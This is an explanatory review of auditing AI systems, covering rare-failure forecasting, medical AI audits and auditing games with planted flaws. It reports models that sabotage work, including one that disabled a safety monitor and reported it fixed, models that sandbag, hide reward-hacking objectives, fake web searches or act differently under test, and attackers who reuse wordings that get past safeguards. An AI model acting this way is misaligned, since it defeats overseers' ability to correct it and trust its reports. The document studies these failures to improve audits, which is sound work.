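1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in real use, and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of their rarity, where the top query counts as 1 in 1,000 and the tenth as 1 in 100, and fit a straight line.
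4. Extend the line to the scale of real use, for example to the 1-in-100,000 query, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If these scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then about 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 test queries.

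The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. The highest values of many random quantities tend towards one of three patterns, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, this plot is nearly straight at the top end. Jones and colleagues argued that language models follow the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, and then checked this against data, but they didn't prove it.

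The forecasts also give the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment, calculated with the detection formula but with a different p for each query. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that Anthropic's Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, 72% were that close.

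The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter because they could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

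Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and users don't adapt their queries to the model. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were sampled. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but real ones may be millions of times its size.

The method also needs dangerous queries to shade gradually into safe ones, so that near misses in a small sample help predict failures in a large one. A sample of 1,000 questions would contain about one on methotrexate. If questions about other drugs never lead to this error, the other 999 have an elicitation probability of zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. The forecast would probably work better for requests for dangerous chemistry, where many wordings test the same safeguard, than for an isolated mistake about one drug.

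### Newer methods

Estimating how likely a question is to elicit a rare harmful reply can mean asking it thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collects replies from that version, and weights each reply by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as a thousandth of one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

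Their results also show that checking a single reply can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Harmless-looking changes of wording could also make a large difference. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model rephrased it. An auditor who tests one wording of each request may therefore learn very little about other wordings. The method requires the model's weights, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it.

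Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. Their method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. Some older methods search for inputs that trigger the event and give an estimate of zero when they find none, which an auditor could mistake for safety. Parulekar and Liu's method was often the most accurate, but an older one that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. They suggest that the older method may suit cautious audits of catastrophic risks.

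*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows similar techniques from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories, so this work is still some way from a safety audit.

A simpler approach is to run a much larger and more realistic test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses another model to count the bad replies. After release, it compares the forecast with the rate of bad replies users received. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4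 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were usually better where the rate had changed by half or more.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the product, and calculated that with a perfect copy of the product no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold. Much of this error should be fixable, but it is a concern for outside auditors, who seldom get an exact copy.

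Even this test was too small for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their procedure would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. On those assumptions, the result rules out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. The chatbot's dangerous reply, at 1 in 100,000, would have appeared about seven times and might have been missed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards.

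Outside auditors don't usually have 700,000 recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is surprisingly accurate for such old data, but the chats were with OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether they would work as well for other companies' models.

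### When users change, or attack

These calculations assume that tests and real uses are independent draws from the same pool, which is seldom quite true. If the aim is to find out which questions cause failures, asking 100 questions ten times each is closer to running 100 tests than 1,000. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a huge number of tests may not represent real use.

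Safeguards are also often less independent than they look. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous reply in 100. If its misses were unrelated to the chatbot's mistakes, adding it would cut the rate of dangerous replies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A filter built from a similar language model might well repeat the chatbot's error about methotrexate and so let nearly all of the dangerous replies through.

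The pool of questions can change after the audit. If a shortage of other arthritis drugs made methotrexate questions 20 times as common, the chatbot's overall failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, even though the chatbot had not changed. At 100 million questions a day, that is 20,000 dangerous replies instead of 1,000. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the lifetime of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during that time may explain part of this. An auditor can limit the problem by using recent conversations and repeating the test, but testing on past questions cannot establish how a system will handle future ones.

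The assumption doesn't hold for attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. They look for the 0.1% of inputs where the system fails, much as the pharmacist does, and can reuse any they find. If a certain wording gets past a safeguard 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of success. Once someone posts that wording online, thousands of people may try it the same day, so an input too rare to appear in a random sample can become common. A low failure rate on ordinary questions is therefore almost irrelevant to security against attack. A more useful measure is how long skilled attackers take to succeed, which an auditor can find out only by recruiting people with those skills and giving them enough time.

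## Two hospital AI systems: failures that outside specialists found

Doctors have found serious faults in two hospital AI systems by using their knowledge of patients to decide where to look, much as the pharmacist did with methotrexate. One system detects broken hips on X-rays, and the other warns of sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Neither examination was strictly a third-party audit. The radiologist who led the hip study had helped to develop the system, although colleagues at Stanford University supplied some of the test data. The researchers who examined the sepsis system were independent of its vendor but worked at a hospital that used it.

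### A hip-fracture detector that outscored radiologists

Up to 10% of suspected hip fractures go undiagnosed on the first X-ray, which can delay surgery. A team in Adelaide, Australia, trained a neural network to find hip fractures, using 45,786 hip X-rays from one hospital. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) then compared the network with doctors on 400 new X-rays from the same hospital, half of which showed a fracture. The main comparison was with five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints. They used diagnostic screens but knew only that each patient had come to the emergency department.

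The study's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. Part of the gap arose because the researchers counted a radiologist's answer as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". When they also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

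The network found 191 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and wrongly flagged one of the 200 unbroken hips. No doctor in the study did better on either measure, and most evaluations would have ended with these results.

#### The same cut-off at another hospital

The network gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture when the score is above a chosen cut-off, called the operating point. The Adelaide team had set it at 0.62.

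On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the network's AUC was still 0.980, but at the same cut-off it found only 30 of the 40 fractures. With so few fractures, its true sensitivity at Stanford could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, all well below the 95.5% it achieved in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the drop would make the system unusable at Stanford.

The AUC did not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at a new hospital were a tenth of what it would have been in Adelaide, the AUC would be the same, but no X-ray would score above 0.62 and the system would miss every fracture.

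The researchers had to lower the cut-off to 0.0001 to find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures. At that cut-off, the network wrongly flagged 5 of the 41 unbroken hips. The researchers chose and tested the new cut-off on the same X-rays, so these results are probably a little optimistic. A hospital could correct the cut-off using a sample of its own X-rays, but it would first have to know there was a problem.

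#### Six patients with abnormal bones

The team also looked for groups of patients on whom the network did badly, comparing its results by sex, age, and the type and location of the fracture. They found nothing alarming. The radiologists had a higher AUC than the network only on subtle fractures (0.982 compared with 0.964). Doctors need the most help with these fractures, but there were only nine of them.

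A radiologist then reviewed the network's ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team went back through all 400 X-rays and found six patients with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). The network was wrong about three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

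Six patients are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. If someone had chosen these six patients in advance, three or more errors among them would have occurred by chance less than once in 4,000 tries. But the radiologist noticed the group because it contained errors, and anyone who considers enough groups will find some that look bad by luck. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable. They aimed to identify possible failures for later testing on a larger sample.

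The radiologist also found that the network had missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would consider easy to see. Heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the network suggested that it missed the fracture because it relied on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and ignored the outer edge, where the break was clear. Such maps are not very reliable, though, and the team drew no firm conclusion from one error.

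The researchers left hips with metal implants out of the test, although these were more than a quarter of the hips in the original collection. They also had no data on race or ethnicity.

### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), an earlier paper that Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, describes the general problem. Medical data sets have coarse labels. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different and have different consequences for patients. A system can do well on a label overall while failing on one of the kinds it covers. The paper calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

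Suppose a hip-fracture detector is tried on 1,000 patients with fractures, 50 of whom have abnormal bones.

| Patients with fractures | Number | Fractures found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal bones | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Abnormal bones | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 956 | 95.6% |

The overall sensitivity, an excellent 95.6%, doesn't reveal the fault. Comparing men with women wouldn't reveal it either if abnormal bones are equally common in both, because the sensitivity would be 95.6% for each. But at a clinic for bone disease, where 40% of patients might have abnormal bones, the same system would find only about 79% of fractures.

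A system for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, performed much better on patients who had a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Its AUC was 0.94 for these patients, 0.77 for those without a drain and 0.87 overall. The system had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it did best on patients whose doctors had already diagnosed the condition.

The 2019 paper gives three ways to find such groups. An expert can list the important subtypes in advance and label them, someone can review the errors for a pattern, or software can sort the images into clusters. The Adelaide team used the first two. The first alone would have missed the abnormal bones, which were not on the list.

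Software has improved since but still has limits. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing groups based on hospital records cannot reveal a fault that depends on something nobody recorded, such as a subtle difference in how the images were taken. Clustering can miss it too, because developers train networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for exposing subgroups when the necessary labels are missing. Tools like this could save a radiologist a lot of searching, but somebody still has to decide whether a cluster of errors is medically meaningful.

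### The medical algorithmic audit

The hip-fracture team followed a procedure that Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out in *The medical algorithmic audit*. It has five steps:

1. Define what the system is for, who will use it and which outcomes are so bad that they should never happen.
2. Map how the system and the patient's care could go wrong, and rank the possible failures.
3. Collect the test data, earlier results, documents and, if possible, the model.
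4. Read individual errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to make the system fail.
5. Judge the likely harm to patients and decide what to do about it.

For the second step, Liu and colleagues use an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditor scores each possible failure for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to notice in time, then combines the scores into a risk priority number. In the hip-fracture audit, the highest severity score, 4, meant that a failure could cause injury or death, and the highest frequency score, also 4, meant that it would happen several times a day. The team left out the third score because hospital staff would have trouble noticing most of the failures. The risk priority number helps the auditor decide which failures to test first, which matters when a radiologist has to label the X-rays by hand. The scores are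 subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against using the number as a measure of safety.

Adversarial testing, part of the fourth step, means simulating a bad case and watching what the system does. DeGrave and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, showed that left and right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. Hospitals change how they position patients, so such errors could occur even though people rarely try to fool X-ray software.

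The last step requires medical judgement because the same error rate can be tolerable in one clinic and dangerous in another. A developer might retrain the system or change its cut-off. A hospital might have a doctor check every result, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it entirely. For the hip-fracture detector, Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring patients with deformed bones and excluding them if the fault is confirmed. They add that excluding a group can leave it with worse care than everyone else.

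Liu and colleagues think that black-box access gives an auditor most of the benefit of white-box access. That is plausible for a network that reads one kind of X-ray and returns one number, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot. Liu and colleagues don't settle who should do these audits. Few people have both the clinical and computational skills required, and medical schools don't teach them together.

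### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells US hospitals electronic health record software and a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the original version, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the model's scores across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model predicted it with an AUC of 0.63.

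At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors had usually begun treatment already. The alarm identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

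In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why their results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its start from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

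In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters. They calculated the same model's performance in three ways, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
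| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest timing, the model did slightly worse than chance. This was probably because its inputs included antibiotic orders, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected, much as the lung system detected the chest drain. Some of the drop may also be because the model has less information about a patient early in a hospital stay.

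The original sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. Two of the studies used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so their results are not fully independent. The third covered nine other hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. All of these results were below Epic's range.

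Epic released a much better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it fell only slightly when they counted just predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so it may have worked tolerably well at some hospitals. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

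The new version has the same problem with its operating point as the hip-fracture detector. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. False alarms are still common. At these thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there.

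### Independence, local data and clinical knowledge

The hip-fracture detector's own developers found and published its faults, so independence was not essential in that case. But they had declared no competing interests, whereas Epic had a product in hundreds of hospitals. Independence gave the Michigan researchers the freedom to reject Epic's definition of sepsis and publish an embarrassing result. Vendors' figures aren't always too high, though. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's figure of 0.80.

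Local data revealed the shifted operating points. Anyone with correctly labelled X-rays from Stanford could have found that the detector missed a quarter of the fractures, without knowing much about hips. A test on local data could still have missed the sepsis alarm's failure, because the 0.87 in Kamran and colleagues' results was itself measured on Michigan patients. A hospital that tested the alarm on its own patients and counted every prediction could have concluded that it worked even better than Epic said.

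Clinical knowledge was therefore decisive in the sepsis case. Someone had to know that billing codes are a poor record of who had sepsis, and that an alert is almost useless once the patient is on antibiotics. Clinical knowledge also helped explain the hip-fracture detector's errors, which a radiologist connected with Paget's disease in 2022 after looking at ten X-rays. A current language model could probably suggest Paget's disease if an auditor asked it which conditions to test, so this kind of knowledge may become easier to get.

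### How reliable are clinicians as reviewers?

Researchers have compared doctors' reviews of AI output with scores from a second language model, known as an LLM judge. Most of these studies test whether the judge can apply criteria people have already written, which is easier than detecting that the criteria are wrong.

LLM judges do well when the criteria are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that classified answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports.

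AI judges are less dependable on questions of clinical reasoning. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight judges on five clinical tasks, and every judge had at least one task on which it agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with each other. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the answers an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59%. An auditor using only GPT-5 would have seriously underrated the system, though newer models may do better.

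Judges can also be too generous. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers, so a vote among them would not have removed the bias. But in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges tended to be stricter than clinicians, so an auditor can't assume that judges err in one direction and adjust the scores. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which seems sensible given how much the results vary.

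But physicians often disagree too. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, a large collection of AI answers to health questions. A model used as a judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In *PatientAgentBench*, clinicians' scores on one criterion were within one point of each other only 63% of the time.

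Marks also differed by seniority in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, where a senior ophthalmologist graded answers about eye problems more harshly than a trainee did. The senior doctor agreed with the LLM judge more often than with the trainee on accuracy (89.5% vs. 83.8%), but less often on completeness (73.3% vs. 79.5%). Completeness may be harder for an LLM to judge because it requires identifying what an answer leaves out.

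Experts also overlook things they would recognise if they noticed them. Liu and colleagues report that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. A second reader can catch some of these. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three radiologists independently reviewed a model's answers, then settled their disagreements with a senior radiologist.

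That study's LLM judge agreed with the final verdicts 90.5% of the time. It gave top marks to an inaccurate answer in only 2 of 1,200 cases, a rate described in the study as negligible. But most of the 1,200 answers may have been accurate, and an auditor needs to know what share of the inaccurate ones received top marks. If 20 answers were inaccurate, that share was 10%.

The same problem makes it hard to show that any reviewer, human or machine, can catch the worst errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, notes that test sets contain few examples of severe harm. A reviewer that catches all ten dangerous answers in a test set could still miss as many as 26% of such answers in general.

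## Experiments with planted flaws: what auditors find at each level of access

When auditors find three flaws in a real system, nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves, in an experiment they call an auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and often to hide it. A blue team then examines the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the red team knows the answer, it can count how often the blue team finds the flaw. That rate indicates how far to trust an audit that finds no flaws.

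In some games the blue team also receives models with no planted flaw. These make it possible to measure false alarms, which matters because an auditor who calls every model dangerous will never miss a flaw.

### A model with a secret goal

Most later auditing games borrow from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective that involved reward hacking. They trained it on documents describing the behaviour, and also trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams of people then tried to discover what was wrong, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed had only black-box access, whereas a successful team had the model's weights and training data.

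The result fits the view that auditors need to see inside a model, but it is weak evidence by itself. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be this one.

The way the flaw was planted may also have favoured the teams with more access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that two kinds of tool were key to winning this game: interpretability tools, which help auditors make sense of a model's activations, and a search engine that finds training documents by their meaning. Such a search can turn up the documents used to plant the flaw. A flaw that arose by accident would probably have no such documents describing it.

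### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because they then know the answer, and there are too few experts to repeat it with hundreds of teams. Anthropic therefore built three AI agents to do auditors' work and tested them on models with planted flaws.

The first agent investigated the model from the hidden-objective game, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the other reports would be wrong, so repetition helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both success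 rates may be too high.

The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and looked for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

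#### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know which tools help an automated auditor most. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everybody else normally. The team planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

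The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right. A company that received these guesses would have to investigate all ten. The benchmark also contains no models without planted flaws, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one.

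| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue a reply that somebody else has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
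| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access, though it must be broader than a chat window. Without the helper model, they did no better than chat, partly because the agent underused them. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have had the target continue raw text, it never did.

Making the target write the user's side of a conversation worked well on the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. These models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which helped the agent identify the behaviour. It did so in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

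White-box tools did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism once in 16 attempts with chat alone, but 14 times with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded 15 times.

How the researchers had trained the models affected success as much as the tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on average they lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

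The agent often wasted good evidence, so these results don't show that seeing inside a model is of little use. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An interpretability tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and half of these attempts pursued theories from the summaries. A stronger agent or a human specialist might have got much more from the same tools.

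### What a human reader adds

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, a result that tossing a coin for each model would produce about 3% of the time.

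The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Similarly, the hip-fracture detector's average had hidden its trouble with abnormal bones. Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one transcript from the experiment, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs, then reported the problem fixed.

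This case was easy in one respect because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But the benign models made the game harder because they misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. Compared with a released model's lower scores, all three saboteurs would have stood out without a human reader.

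### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities, could appear to lack dangerous skills when tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a blue team investigated five models. Two underperformed on purpose and three were harmless. A red team had given the models odd habits to confuse the blue team.

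In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

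Taylor and colleagues describe the second score as worse than chance, but with five models, coin tosses would do as badly or worse half the time. The game therefore can't show that the blue team was worse than a guesser, only that three or four specialists with considerable access and several weeks of labour could fail to do any better. The activation tools correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless models, and the team had trouble deciding whether to trust them.

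Further training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagger. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they rely on a test. Outside auditors can do this only if the company lets them retrain the model.

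### When queries are enough

Liu and Yang (2026) found the opposite with much simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, they trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' risk of death, or of either death or dependence on others, within six months. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others made the risk jump at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

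GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit the details of imaginary patients and see the predicted risks. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models (96%), and a typical audit took 16 minutes. For two of the clean models, Liu and Yang also gave the agent the weights, but this barely improved its description of how the models behaved.

The task was easier than finding a fault in a chatbot because each patient had only 25 characteristics, the model replied with an exact number, and it did not try to conceal anything. The flaws were also large. In an affected group, a predicted risk of 50% fell to 27%. Each group contained 6% to 13% of patients, so even random queries would have hit it often, whereas the medicines chatbot gave its dangerous reply once in 100,000 questions. The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed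 risk factors.

The agent also raised many false or trivial alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of these failed the check they had fixed in advance. Most of the problems that failed did exist in the model but were small. For 15% of the 1,089 reports, the researchers could not find the problem in the model. The agent listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which would help a reader who knew that the model had a serious flaw.

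A reader who did not know whether a model was flawed would learn very little from an audit that reported a problem, because 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also reported at least one. If one model in ten were seriously flawed, such a report would raise the chance that the model was flawed only from 10% to about 11%. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test each of the agent's claims on the model before a person reads it.

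They also wrote an ordinary script to look for the same three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. They had built their own knowledge into the script, including a list of established risk factors, while the agent's instructions only named the three kinds of flaw. So once experts know what can go wrong, a simple program may be enough to check for it. An AI agent would be more useful if it could find flaws that nobody had described to it, but this experiment did not test that.

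### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditing games compare a few fixed bundles of resources, so it is hard to tell which resource changed the result. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources separately. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict.

A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of the hidden layers, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. "Data" meant the number of queries, and "computing power" meant the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe.

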